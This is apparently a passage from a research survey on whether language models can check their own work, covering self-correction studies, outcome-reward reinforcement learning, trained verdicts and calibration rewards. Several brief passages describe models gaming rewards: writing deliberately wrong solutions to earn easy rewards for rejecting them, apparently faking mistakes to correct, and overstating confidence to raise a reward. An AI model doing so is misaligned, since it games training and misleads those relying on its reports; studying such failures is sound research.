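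*Self-Correction Bench* suggests that models might catch more of their errors if shown their work as if someone else had written it, but the errors it planted were not the models' own. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends having a model review its output in a new session for the same reason, but doesn't measure the blind spot directly. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8%. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch, but it also means that they still missed about nine in ten of these errors.

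In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran nearly the reverse experiment, hiding the source of every answer and varying which model had made the error. Six small vision-language models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged all six models' wrong answers in a fresh context. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than the other models' errors. Even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each error was, the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher for a model's own errors. If a model accepts 60% of other models' errors, for example, those odds mean it accepts between 78% and 93% of its own.

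No label could have caused this, so shared misconceptions are the more likely reason. They would also explain why a model that solved the question again from scratch, without seeing its earlier wrong answer, repeated the same error or a compatible one in 79% of cases.

Overall, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. Medical images may be an unusually hard case for self-verification, since the false acceptance rate was 22 to 34 points lower on general image questions. There is also no obvious shortcut for checking an answer about an image, as there is for checking a factorisation by multiplying two primes. To check whether a shadow is on the left lung, the model has to look for it again.

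As a shortcut, Jin and colleagues had the model turn the disagreement between its answer and a rival answer into one small question about the image. A fresh copy of the model answered that question without seeing either answer. This overturned 23.9% of the false acceptances but also 12.1% of the correct ones, so the odds that an accepted answer was right rose by only about 15%.

Models may also check answers leniently because of what training rewards. *When Verification Fails* (2026) suggests that most training tasks reward a model for finding some evidence in favour of an answer. A proper check has to confirm that every condition holds. For example, a single repeated digit in any row, column or box makes a Sudoku solution wrong, even if some rows are correct.

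### Self-critique against real feedback

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of the improvements reported in early work on self-correction depended on the answer key. In those experiments, a model answered, reviewed its answer and tried again, but the experimenters used the key to stop the loop as soon as the answer was correct. Huang and colleagues ran the same loop with and without the key, for up to two rounds. The figures are per cent accuracy.

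| Model and test | First answer | Model decides when to stop, round two | Answer key decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

With the answer key, the model revises only its wrong answers. On a multiple-choice test like CommonSenseQA, knowing when to try again helps a great deal, because anyone can find the right option by guessing until one is accepted. Without the key, GPT-3.5 on GSM8K changed right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse.

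Some of the loss came from the wording of the prompt. After one round of review on GSM8K, Llama-2's accuracy fell from 62% to 43.5% when it was told to report serious problems, but only to 58% when it was told to verify the answer and explain. Still, Huang and colleagues found no wording that raised accuracy. They also argue that any critique should be compared with a majority vote over the same number of answers. When three copies of a GPT-3.5 model debated for two rounds, writing nine answers in all, they reached 83.0% on GSM8K, while a vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

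Stechly and colleagues made the comparison on problems where a program can check any solution, rather than only match it to an answer key. GPT-4 had to combine four numbers to make 24, colour graphs so that no two connected points share a colour, and plan how to stack blocks. "Mystery Blocksworld" is the block-stacking task with its words disguised. Either GPT-4 or a sound program checked the answers, and the loop of answering and checking ran for up to 15 rounds. Each figure is the percentage of 100 problems solved.

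| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program says only "wrong" | Program names the first error | 15 separate tries, program picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

On three of the four tasks, self-critique did worse than taking the first answer. The cause differed from the one in the medical study. On graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected nearly every solution, right or wrong. It accepted 6.5% of wrong solutions and 4% of right ones, so its approval was weak evidence of an error.

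The Game of 24 results are harder to explain. GPT-4 accepted 79% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, which makes it a decent checker. With a starting accuracy of 5% and independent attempts, the retry model predicts about 26% accuracy after 15 rounds, but the loop reached only 3%. The error rates were measured on a wider range of puzzles that were easier on average than those in the test, which may explain part of the shortfall. GPT-4 also read its own critiques between attempts, and Stechly and colleagues found these full of mistakes. Error rates measured on one set of problems evidently can't safely predict how well a loop will do on another.

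The table also separates the effect of judging an answer right or wrong from the effect of explaining its errors. Asking GPT-4 the same question 15 times and letting a program pick a correct answer did about as well as sending feedback, except in Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from making many guesses and having a reliable signal for when to stop. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) likewise reports that self-correction works in tasks with reliable external feedback.

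### Reasoning models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had not been trained to write long chains of thought that include corrections. For models that had, the most comparable evidence comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, which covers Qwen3 and models from the DeepSeek-R1 family on nine sets of problems, including GSM8K and Sudoku. These models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers again after finishing them, while older models gained somewhat more.

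The researchers also searched the answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, against 1 to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They suggest that reasoning models have already used their ability to check by the time they answer. The wrong answers that remain are the ones their checks missed, so running much the same check again would change little. A gap near zero after the trace therefore doesn't show whether the checking inside it was useful.

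Recovering from Tsui's planted errors is closer to checking within a trace, and reasoning models do it well. Their blind spot was small and sometimes negative. Qwen3-14B, which can run with or without a chain of thought, recovered from errors in its own reply 84% of the time with one and 12% without. Adding "Wait" when there was no chain of thought raised the 12% to 87%, so much of the advantage seems to come from starting to check at all. But because the errors were planted, these results don't show whether reasoning models can recover from their own misconceptions.

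*When Does Verification Pay Off?* reports that the better a model was at solving problems, the more often it accepted wrong answers from itself or other models in its family. It accepted wrong answers from other families slightly less often. Better solvers make subtler errors, which could account for some of the increase. But checking also helped less when the solver's and the checker's answers were more alike, as one would expect if they share misconceptions. Checks across families brought the largest gains, although the other families often included weaker solvers, whose answers leave more to improve.

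Repeating the check doesn't remove such errors. Jin and colleagues let their models revise answers over five rounds, using their own verdicts as feedback. Depending on the dataset, between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers ended up both wrong and accepted, and the models corrected at most 6%. Unlike GPT-3.5, which had changed right answers to wrong ones, these models mostly kept answers that were already wrong.

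None of these newer studies compares a reasoning model's own check with a sound checker the way Stechly and colleagues did for GPT-4, so it is unclear how much of the earlier performance gap between self-checking and real feedback remains.

### What a failed test adds

Many language models now work as agents, acting through tools such as a code interpreter. Suppose an agent writes a function that counts the days between two dates and then runs the project's tests. One test fails, and the output shows that the function returned 29 instead of the expected 28. This message enters the context in the middle of the trace, so everything the model writes afterwards can depend on it. It plays much the same role as the reward r in RL².

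The message has two advantages over the model's own verdict. The interpreter carries out the calculation exactly, regardless of what the model has learned about leap years, and the expected value, 28, comes from someone who knew that 1900 was not a leap year. The model would have gained neither advantage by counting the days again. A tool can also report facts that the model could not work out from the context by reasoning, such as which version of a library is installed.

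Stechly and colleagues used sound checkers of this kind. For the Game of 24, they used a standard algebra library, which could report that 1 + 1 + 4 + 6 equals 12, not 24. For the planning tasks, they used a program that follows a plan step by step and identifies the first action that can't be carried out. Their results suggest that a plain pass or fail provides most of the benefit on some tasks, while the location of the error matters a good deal on others.

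Tests lose one of their advantages if the agent writes them itself, because they can contain the same mistake as the code. An agent with the wrong rule for leap years will probably write a test that expects 29 days in February when the correct answer is 28. The function returns 29 and the test passes, which shows only that the program matches the agent's misconception. Running the code still catches slips, such as an error in a loop, that make the program do something the agent didn't intend.

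Another limitation of external tests is that they cover only some inputs, so wrong programs can pass them, as Stroebl and colleagues found. An agent whose tests all pass still has to judge for itself whether the program is right on other inputs, including any that a grader will try later.

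## How does a reward for the final answer teach a model to check its work?

Models often write more checks as training goes on, even when the grader scores only their final answers. Under GRPO, each trace gets one score, and the algorithm reinforces or discourages every token in the trace equally. It gives no special treatment to a comparison with the target or a line such as "let me verify".

The usual explanation is that traces with checks reach the right answer more often. Training makes every step in a successful trace more likely, including the checks.

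### How a check earns credit

Suppose a model writes 16 traces for one problem. Eight contain a check, and four of those end in the right answer. Only two of the eight without a check do. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each right trace gets an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one gets −0.77. The advantage averages +0.26 over the traces with a check and −0.26 over the others. Training therefore makes checks somewhat more likely, even though half of the traces with a check ended in a wrong answer.

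Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a general version of this for sound reasoning. Let p be the share of traces whose reasoning is sound, α the probability that such a trace reaches the right answer, and β the same probability for the rest. With many traces per problem and a standard deviation of σ, the expected advantages are

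sound traces: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

unsound traces: −p(α − β)/σ

If α is larger than β, sound reasoning becomes more common. The theorem is about sound reasoning, but the algebra works for any feature of a trace, so p could also be the share of traces that contain a check.

Training can reinforce a feature of a trace that didn't cause the success. If a trace contains a lucky guess followed by a pointless check, the check gets full credit. Wen and colleagues found that flawed reasoning had survived this way when they reproduced DAPO, an open training recipe similar to R1-Zero's, on a 32-billion-parameter base model. After 400 steps, the model answered most of its training questions correctly almost every time. For the median question, though, another language model judged the reasoning sound in only about 70% of the correct answers. Training could no longer do much to fix the flawed reasoning,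 because when every answer in a group is correct, every trace has an advantage of zero.

Failed attempts inside a successful trace receive credit too. In the Countdown trace, training would reinforce the attempts that gave 18 and 31 as strongly as the one that gave 29. In *Learning to Correct*, Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2026) examine a setting where an external verifier passes or fails every attempt, which allows finer credit. They derive that the credit for a failed attempt should equal the probability that a later attempt succeeds, which is the value of the trace at that point. They also prove that crediting the whole trace with its final result gives the correct update on average, but with more noise. A helpful check will therefore be reinforced eventually, but this may take many traces.

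Rewarding the final answer also influences the verdict to some extent. Suppose the model has an answer that is right with probability c. Accepting it gives an expected reward of c, while rejecting it gives V, the expected reward from continuing. The best policy accepts when c is greater than V. It would reject an answer that is 60% likely to be right if the remaining tokens would bring success 80% of the time, but accept it if they would do so only 30% of the time. Outcome reward therefore favours verdicts that separate right answers from wrong ones, but favours strict verdicts only while there are enough tokens left to try again. Yu and colleagues explained the lenient checks of their tiny transformers similarly.

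### More attempts or better attempts

In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a simple model to explain how outcome reward lengthens traces: the retry model with a perfect check and at most k attempts. If each attempt fails with probability p, the whole trace fails with probability p^k.

Training can lower p, the chance that an attempt fails, or raise k, the number of attempts. With p = 0.8 and k = 5, a third of traces fail. Lowering p to 0.7 cuts this to 17%, while keeping p at 0.8 and raising k to 10 cuts it to 11%. Without a useful check, a higher k doesn't help, so a model can get more reward only by making better guesses.

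To see how the two quantities change, the researchers trained a small policy on an artificial task with 100 possible actions, one of them correct, and an extra action that stops the trace. The reward was 1 if the policy chose the correct action within 100 steps and 0 if it stopped first or ran out of steps. At the start, the policy was likely to stop and very unlikely to choose the correct action.

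Under GRPO, the average trace grew from 15 actions to 45 as stopping became less likely. Once traces were long enough to include the correct action fairly often, training raised the probability of that action directly, and the traces became shorter again. In p^k terms, k rose first and then p fell. The traces of the language models in the same paper did not shorten in this way, which Setlur and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of finding shortcuts to right answers on real problems.

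In this task, the trace ends automatically when the correct action appears, so the policy never has to check anything. The task can explain why a model that checks well learns to keep trying, but not how a model learns to check.

### Countdown and multiplication

Setlur and colleagues then looked for the same effect in Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. They say a model has an asymmetry between checking and generating if traces in which a check follows an attempt earn more reward than traces with attempts in general, even though an ideal policy would need no checks. This is close to the condition α > β for traces with and without checks. It differs from the gap that Song and colleagues measured by filtering finished answers, and it bears more directly on what training will reinforce.

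In Countdown, testing an equation takes much less work than finding one. Multiplying two five-digit numbers mostly lacks this asymmetry, because the only ways to check the whole product are to multiply again or to divide, and both are about as hard as the original task. The intermediate products are easier to check, but Llama seldom checked them.

The researchers therefore made a second version of the multiplication task. They prompted two stronger models to write solutions with a line beginning "Check:" wherever a step could be verified, then fine-tuned Llama on those solutions before reinforcement learning. The training budget in the table is the maximum number of tokens per trace.

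| Task | As the training budget grew | When given more tokens than in training |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Accuracy and length both rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens | Steady gains at 8 to 16 times the training budget |
| Multiplication | Accuracy rose from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, then levelled off, while length fluctuated | At most 2% gain at 16 times the compute |
| Multiplication after fine-tuning on checks | Traces grew longer | Clear further gains |

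The two multiplication runs may differ in more than the asymmetry, though Setlur and colleagues treat it as the only difference. Solutions from stronger models may also have taught Llama to multiply more accurately or to write more. And fine-tuning gave the model a habit of checking, but not necessarily skill at it. So the experiment supports the narrower claim that outcome reward makes traces longer and more useful when the model already writes checks that help.

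The Countdown runs also offer some evidence that the model uses its earlier attempts. If attempts were independent, removing the latest one from the context would not change the probability of the next one. Over training, that probability depended increasingly on the latest attempt, and the model became less likely to repeat what it had just tried. For a fixed total number of attempts, making them all in one trace also increasingly outperformed spreading them over separate traces. The retry model cannot explain this. However, much of the improvement could come from avoiding repeats, which an ordinary search program also does.

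### What failed traces teach

When a trace ends in a wrong answer, training lowers the probability of all its tokens, including the one that ended it. Since the probabilities of the possible next tokens add up to 1, something else must become more likely at that point, such as "Wait" followed by another attempt. If the longer trace reaches the right answer, training reinforces the continuation.

Setlur and colleagues compared GRPO with a version that learned only from successful traces. On Countdown with five numbers, this version soon stopped adding attempts and was less accurate than GRPO. Its choice of next token also became more predictable, and it tried fewer distinct equations. On competition mathematics problems, its number of checks per trace fell.

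Multiplication served as a control. For the original Llama, ignoring failures made little difference to accuracy or the number of checks. For the Llama that had learned to check, training with GRPO on both successes and failures led to many more checks and much higher accuracy, but checks stayed rare when it trained on successes alone. Discouraging the model from stopping therefore increased checking only if the model had useful checks to write.

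Failures can also discourage long traces, because a trace that reaches the token limit before giving an answer scores 0, however promising its search was. When the researchers trained a model on easy mathematics problems with a limit of 4,000 tokens, it did best at that length but gained nothing when they raised the limit from 8,000 to 32,000. A training limit of 16,000 made learning so noisy that the model did worse at 16,000 tokens than one trained at 8,000. Adding hard problems at the 8,000-token limit shortened the traces, since the long searches those problems needed often reached the limit.

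So the same reward can teach a model to check more or to check less, depending on the token limit and the difficulty of the problems. To address this, Setlur and colleagues use a curriculum that raises both together. For each set of problems, they choose the smallest limit at which doubling the tokens would improve the current model's performance by no more than about 20%. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, which was already a reasoning model, on easy problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens and then on harder ones with a limit of 16,000. The table gives per cent scores on two mathematics competitions.

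| Competition | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | One answer | 35.5 | 43.8 |
| AIME 2025 | At least one of 32 answers right | 65.2 | 67.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | One answer | 22.2 | 24.7 |
| HMMT 2025 | At least one of 32 answers right | 54.9 | 56.1 |

The trained model kept improving up to 32,000 tokens, twice its longest training limit. It also did better than when the researchers repeatedly appended "Wait" to force it to continue. Most of the gain on AIME came from more reliably solving problems the model could already solve sometimes. Setlur and colleagues take the higher scores over 32 answers as a sign that the model discovered new solutions, but the 2-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to less than one of the test's 30 problems.

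### Did the reward create the checking?

The language models in *e3* could check their work to some extent before their reinforcement learning began, or had learned to from examples. At the start of 2025, it was unclear whether outcome reward could teach a model to check its work without that existing ability or those examples.

Xiang and colleagues thought it unlikely that a reward for the final answer would teach a model to check its work, arguing in January 2025 that "meta-RL does not arise from standard RL". Their theoretical reason is a result by Ghosh and colleagues (2021). When an agent doesn't know which task it faces, a policy that standard training has optimised for reward can do arbitrarily worse on a new task than one that accounts for its uncertainty, for instance by exploring first. The coding system they discuss fits this argument. After training with only one attempt per problem,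 it was worse than the untrained model at solving new problems with many samples, but after training with three attempts it was better.

They also drew on SCoRe, a method from Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues' *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). SCoRe has a model attempt a problem twice with no outside feedback in between. Fine-tuning on examples of corrected mistakes had not been enough to teach a model to correct itself this way. According to Xiang and colleagues, the model got better at correcting the mistakes in the examples but worse at correcting its own, which were different.

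Plain reinforcement learning on the summed reward of both attempts failed in another way, by collapsing into a policy that didn't explore. This is unsurprising, because a model that answers correctly at once and repeats itself earns 2, while one that corrects a mistake earns 1, so a good strategy is to improve the first answer and copy it. To address this, SCoRe added a training stage that, like E-RL², rewards only the last attempt, before a later stage restores the reward for both. Ildiz and colleagues saw a similar bias towards the first attempt when they rewarded each attempt for its own result, even though their model received a verifier's feedback. They corrected for this by weighting each attempt by the estimated chance that all later ones would fail, which improved second attempts.

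Xiang and colleagues' own evidence came from prompting several models to solve MATH problems and searching the solutions for phrases such as "I made a mistake" or "let me reconsider". With plain prompts, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, fewer than 0.5% of solutions contained such a phrase. For Llama 3.1 70B, a prompt that invited the model to reflect and backtrack raised the rate to 12.65%, and one that also demanded verification raised it to 25.67%. The rate for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed between 1% and 4%.

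The added reflection did not consistently improve accuracy. On the easiest problems, the verification prompt often more than doubled the number of tokens for the same accuracy, and solutions with corrections were more likely to be wrong than those without. Xiang and colleagues suspect that the models were copying the style of careful reasoning and perhaps even faking mistakes to correct them.

If corrections lower the chance of success on a given problem, α is smaller than β and outcome reward will make them less frequent. But models also have more mistakes to correct on hard problems, so solutions with corrections could fail more often even if every correction helped. GRPO compares only traces for the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems don't affect the comparison. The prompting results therefore don't show whether training would reinforce such corrections.

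Later that month, DeepSeek-AI published its results for R1-Zero. The model was trained without worked examples of reasoning, which made it close to the case that Xiang and colleagues had doubted. DeepSeek-AI reported that the model's traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training and that reflective words such as "wait" became several times more frequent. In one trace from partway through training, the model paused in the middle of an algebra problem to recheck its steps. Counting reflective words doesn't show whether the checks were useful, but accuracy rose over the same period.

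The reward did not have to create reflection from nothing. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero started, already produced passages of self-reflection. The models that Xiang and colleagues prompted rarely reflected, perhaps because they had been through assistant training, and Tsui found that typical assistant data contains few correction markers. Even if only 0.5% of traces contained reflection, a batch of 512 would include two or three examples on average that training could reinforce.

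Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested the role of the starting model more directly in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They trained two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown puzzles with the same reinforcement learning, and Qwen improved far more. Before training, Qwen already verified results, backtracked, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target, habits that Llama mostly lacked. When the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits, the same reinforcement learning brought it to Qwen's level or beyond. Examples with wrong final answers worked about as well as examples with right ones, so Llama had mostly been missing the habits rather than knowledge of how to solve the puzzles.

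Setlur and colleagues started their Countdown runs from a Llama model that Gandhi and colleagues had fine-tuned, so the results on that task show outcome reward amplifying habits the model had already learned from fine-tuning.

Amplification can still produce something new in practice. Suppose a base model tries again after a failed attempt 10% of the time. It would choose to try again ten times in a row in only one of every ten billion traces. If training raises the rate to 90%, it would do so in about 35% of traces. In a blog post, Setlur and Kumar argue that when token limits are short and the training problems are narrow, reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what the base model already does. They argue that reinforcement learning discovers new strategies when it can chain familiar skills into traces that the base model would almost never write.

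The question has been hard to settle because the result depends on how answers are counted. On AIME problems, Wen and colleagues' base model caught up with its trained version when given enough tries, as if training had only made it more reliable. When they counted a correct answer only if a judge model found the reasoning sound, the trained version stayed ahead even at 1,024 tries. Base models apparently guess some answers they can't derive. This comparison depends on the judge's accuracy, though the researchers checked some of its decisions by hand.

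### Judging answers and judging reasoning

Writing more checks doesn't necessarily make a model a better judge of its own work. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) measured this after reinforcement learning in five domains: mathematics, coding, science, following instructions and using tools as an agent. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples, then used GRPO to train one copy per domain and another on a mix of all five. They also merged the single-domain models in two ways.

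Each model then judged its own work on four tests, seeing either the final answer alone or the whole chain of thought. Training had not rewarded these verdicts. The table gives percentage scores for four of the nine models.

| Model | AIME 2024 accuracy | Judging AIME answers alone | Judging AIME chains | Judging answers alone, four tests | Judging chains, four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 56.0 | 72.9 | 91.8 | 71.8 | 83.3 |
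| Mathematics | 77.7 | 81.2 | 93.8 | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| Agent tasks | 57.6 | 76.7 | 95.3 | 77.1 | 91.1 |
| All five mixed | 81.2 | 86.7 | 86.2 | 73.9 | 58.1 |

Across the nine models, those that did better on the tests tended to be better at judging answers alone (a correlation of 0.63) but worse at judging whole chains of thought (−0.53). *To Mix or To Merge* concludes that a model's sense of whether an answer is right develops along with its ability to produce one, while its ability to check the reasoning carefully can degrade.

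Both parts of that conclusion are uncertain because each model judged its own answers, so the better models had more right answers to judge. If the judging score is the share of verdicts that match the truth, a model that accepted every answer would get a score equal to its accuracy. On AIME, the fine-tuned model beat that baseline by 17 points when it saw only its answers. The mathematics model beat it by 3.5 points and the mixed model by 5.5. The higher scores of the mathematics and mixed models could therefore come from having more right answers to accept, even if they got no better at telling right from wrong.

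The negative correlation depends heavily on the mixed model. It shrinks to about −0.35 when recalculated from the published averages without that model, and to about −0.15 when the agent model is also left out. The mixed model's collapse is uneven, since it scored 86.2% on AIME chains but only 27.5% on chains from IFEval, a test of following instructions.

*To Mix or To Merge* suggests that a judge reading such a chain may see the model's stated plan, for example to write exactly three bullet points, and overlook that the output broke it, which would produce false acceptances. But the mixed model followed the instructions correctly in 93.5% of cases. If the sample it judged was similar, it must have failed to accept at least seven in ten of its correct outputs to score 27.5%. Excessive strictness or verdicts that didn't follow the required format could explain that, but a tendency to trust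 stated plans could not.

The agent model gives a cleaner comparison, because its accuracy on AIME and IFEval was within two points of the fine-tuned model's. Its score for judging whole chains still rose from 91.8% to 95.3% on AIME and from 72.3% to 88.5% on IFEval. During training, it had to respond to tool results before it could finish a task. The researchers think this taught it to monitor its own progress, and that the habit carried over to tasks without tools.

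## What happens when a model's verdicts are trained, or used as the reward?

Rewarding a model for its final answer trains its verdicts only indirectly and can leave them lenient. A more direct method has the model judge an answer and rewards it for agreeing with the grader. A more radical method uses the model's own verdict as the reward, without a grader.

A mistaken verdict has opposite effects under these two methods. Suppose a model accepts a wrong answer. If a grader scores the verdict, the model loses reward and becomes less likely to accept such an answer again. If the verdict is the reward, the wrong answer earns full reward and training makes it more common.

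### Scoring verdicts with the grader

*Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes RISE, a method for training models to check their answers better. It gives an example of a poor check, in which a model was asked for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The model answered 222, confirmed that 222 is divisible by 2 and by 3, and accepted it. But a multiple of 30 must also be divisible by 5, and the right answer is 2,220.

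In RISE, the model first writes eight solutions to each problem in a batch. A rule-based grader compares each final answer with the key and gives 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 if the answer isn't in the required box. For some of the solutions, the model then gets a second prompt, built from a template, that contains the problem, the solution and the grader's scoring rules. It has to critique the solution and give it a score, and the grader's original score is the answer key. If the grader gave a solution −0.5, for example, the model earns 1 for predicting −0.5 and loses 0.5 for predicting 1. A single weight update then trains the model on both the solutions and the verdicts.

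The researchers trained three Qwen2.5 base models this way on 8,523 competition problems and compared them with models that earned rewards for their answers only. The table gives average percentage scores on five sets of mathematics problems. The last column, calculated from the solving scores, shows what each RISE model would get for judging if it called every answer wrong. (Wrong answers outside the box would lower it slightly.)

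| Model size | Solving, answer reward only | Solving, RISE | Judging, answer reward only | Judging, RISE | Judging by rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 24.0 | 24.4 | 26.8 | 74.5 | 75.6 |
| 3B | 32.5 | 33.5 | 35.8 | 74.3 | 66.5 |
| 7B | 41.7 | 42.9 | 46.6 | 69.2 | 57.1 |

Judging accuracy rose by 23 to 48 points, but not all of that gain came from better judgment. On average, the smallest model did no better than if it had rejected every answer. On AIME 2024, it solved 3% of the problems and judged 85% of its answers correctly, while rejecting every answer would have scored up to 97%. On MATH-500, it did learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. It solved 55% of those problems and judged 76% of its answers correctly, more than it could have by accepting all of them or rejecting all of them.

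The comparison models, by contrast, had apparently learned to approve almost anything they wrote. Their judging scores were only 3 to 5 points higher than they would have earned by accepting every answer. The tiny transformers of Yu and colleagues became lenient in a similar way under GRPO.

The gains in solving problems were small, between 0.4 and 1.2 points. For the two larger models, they came mostly from one test, AMC 2023. When each model's own verdicts were used to weight a majority vote over four of its solutions, accuracy rose over a plain vote by 1.9 points for the 7B model and 0.2 points for the 3B model.

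Liu and colleagues also tested whether the model has to train on judging its own current work. Throughout training, they had it judge solutions collected from the final version of a comparison model instead. The resulting models solved problems about as well but judged their own answers much less accurately. As with fine-tuning on examples of corrected mistakes, practice on another model's errors prepared the model poorly to judge its own.

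### Verdicts that steer the trace

RISE trains verdicts on finished solutions, so a verdict can't change the solution it judges. *S2r* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the verdicts inside the trace. The model attempts the problem, judges its attempt, and tries again if the verdict is "incorrect". A "correct" verdict ends the trace, so every false acceptance becomes a wrong final answer, as in the retry model.

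Three models first learned the format from about 3,100 to 4,600 example traces each. A trace contained up to three of the model's own wrong attempts, each with a verdict that it was wrong, and then a correct attempt. The training loss excluded the wrong attempts so that the model learned to recognise them without learning to produce them.

When Ma and colleagues asked existing models to verify an answer, the models usually solved the problem again and compared the results. The researchers preferred checks that examine the answer from another angle, and they compared both kinds on MATH-500. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, re-solving accepted 91% of right first answers and 43% of wrong ones, while the alternative accepted 83% and 32%. In the notation of the retry model, t/f rose from 2.1 to 2.6. It also rose for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 2.6 to 3.5, but fell slightly for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, from 2.8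 to 2.5. Checking from another angle probably helps because a model that solves the problem again can repeat its mistake, but an improvement in two models out of three is weak evidence.

The reinforcement learning that followed compared two rewards, which directly tests whether rewarding verdicts helps. The outcome-level reward depended only on whether the last attempt was right. The step-level reward gave every attempt and every verdict 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. To compute advantages for the step-level reward, the researchers compared each step with other steps that followed the same sequence of rewards, such as −1 for a wrong attempt and then 1 for correctly rejecting it. The table gives average percentage accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems.

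| Model | Before training | After example traces | Then step-level reward | Then outcome-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6 | 36.7 | 38.2 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 35.3 | 42.4 | 44.2 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.6 | 59.3 | 62.0 | 62.4 |

Rewarding the verdicts (a step-level reward) raised their overall accuracy more than rewarding the last attempt alone (an outcome-level reward), but it did not produce better answers. The outcome-level reward consistently improved the share of wrong answers the model catches and the share of accepted answers that are right, which decide whether the final answer is right. Ma and colleagues suggest that a step-level reward improves all verdicts indiscriminately, including those that matter little to the result.

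For the two Qwen models, most of the improvement came from the example traces. The traces may have taught the models more than checking, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B also reached 58.4% after fine-tuning on the same number of long chains of thought from another reasoning model.

There is little published evidence for large models. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 560 billion parameters that practises judging its own traces during reinforcement learning, but only when its progress in solving stalls. Meituan observed that even strong solvers often judge their own work unreliably without the answer key, and that judging typically earns higher rewards than solving. A model could therefore take shortcuts, for example by writing obviously wrong solutions and collecting easy rewards for rejecting them. In response, Meituan focused on hard cases and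 tied the influence of each verdict to the quality of the solution. It reports faster learning and better solutions but gives no figures for either.

### Why honest probabilities can earn the most

A verdict can be a probability instead of a yes or no. Before a model writes its first token, the value of its trace is its pass rate on the problem, the share of its attempts that would succeed. GRPO has no critic to estimate this value, but the model can learn to output an estimate itself.

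Kim, Jang and Yang (2026), in *Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models*, trained models to do so. For each problem, the model writes 16 solutions in response to one prompt and 8 predictions in response to another. The grader scores the solutions, which gives the actual pass rate p. A prediction p̂ then earns

0.01^|p − p̂|

which is 1 for a perfect prediction and about 0.5 for an error of 0.15. The model also earns rewards for predicting how long a right solution will be and which mathematical concepts it will use.

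Under plain GRPO, the model stayed overconfident throughout training, predicting pass rates above 0.8 when its true rate was much lower. With the prediction rewards, its estimates fell sharply over the first 80 steps and then tracked the true rate. Average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems was also higher than with plain GRPO: 49.5% against 42.5% for the 4-billion-parameter model, 55.7% against 51.2% for the 8-billion one, and 60.6% against 56.8% for the 14-billion one. These gains are larger than those of RISE, but they came from all three kinds of prediction together. Accuracy rose as the predictions improved, but this doesn't show that the better predictions caused the rise.

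The predictions can also speed up training. GRPO gets no training signal from a problem that the model always or never solves, so Kim and colleagues skipped problems when the model's predictions agreed on a pass rate of 0 or 1. They also cut off traces that ran well past the predicted length. With both changes, training reached GRPO's accuracy 1.28 times as fast.

Their formula works because p is an average over 16 attempts. It would fail if the model predicted the result of a single attempt, where the outcome is either 0 or 1. For example, if a model has a 70% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.19 for stating 0.7 and 0.70 for stating 1. The model would therefore learn to state 1 whenever it is more likely than not to be right.

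The Brier score avoids this by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome. If an answer is right with probability c and the model states q, the expected penalty is

c(1 − q)² + (1 − c)q² = (q − c)² + c(1 − c)

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the average penalty is smallest when q = c. At c = 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for q = 0.7, 0.25 for q = 0.5 and 0.30 for q = 1.

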